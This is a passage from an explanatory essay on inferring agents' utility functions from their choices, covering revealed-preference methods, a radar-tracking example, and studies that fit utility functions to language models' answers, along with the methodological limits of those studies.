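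Some of these ambiguities matter only when circumstances change. Suppose pressing a button on a machine produces a red or a green token with equal probability. An agent that values each token at 1 has the same reason to press the button as an agent that values red tokens at 2 and green ones at 0. If the machine runs out of red tokens and produces only green ones, only the first agent still has a reason to press it.

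The observer could distinguish these two agents by changing the machine. More generally, if an agent always acts optimally, observing it in enough different environments can remove such ambiguities. As Armstrong and Mindermann emphasise, this doesn't work when the planner is unknown, because the observer can always explain new behaviour with a different planner.

Another approach is to keep every utility function that fits the choices. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies Afriat's theorem to a radar that adapts to the drone it is tracking. The drone's movements act as prices, and the radar's responses as the goods a shopper buys. If the responses satisfy GARP, an observer can construct a set of utility functions and use it to predict what the radar will do next. Krishnamurthy argues that a single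 estimate isn't useful, because these utilities are only ordinal. He also considers how a radar could hide its utility function from an observer.

This method assumes that the agent maximises a utility function that rises with each part of its response. An observer might defend that assumption for a radar by finding out what its designers built it to do. A similar assumption would be harder to defend for the man who eats crisps, because the observer is trying to find out whether more crisps are better for the man.

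### Fitting utility functions to language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked each language model thousands of questions about which of two events it would prefer, then fitted a utility function to its answers, allowing for some random variation. They reported that larger models answered more consistently and that utility functions fitted their answers better. They took this as evidence that the models had acquired values of their own.

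Other researchers doubt that such answers are stable enough to support this conclusion. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested methods of measuring models' cultural values. They found that the models' apparent preferences varied greatly with question format, and that small changes in method could change the results of an evaluation.

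A researcher can reduce some of these effects by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. But if a model always picks the first option, it will pick each event half the time, and the researcher may conclude that it is indifferent between them. In doing so, the researcher assumes that a preference for the first position is an error and not something the model values. This assumption is sensible, but the answers alone don't justify it.

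A utility function that fits an agent's choices well also doesn't separate its values from its beliefs. If a model prefers a $1,000 donation to one charity over the same donation to another, it may value the first charity's cause more, or it may only predict that the second charity would waste the money. A researcher could test this by specifying what each donation would achieve, much as Karni and Schmeidler specified the odds of survival.

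Finally, training might lead a model to give consistent answers about its preferences that have little effect on what it does elsewhere. The fitted utility function would then describe those answers but poorly predict the model's other behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving the model tasks that don't mention preferences but let it bring about one event or the other, and checking whether its actions match the ranking inferred from its answers.
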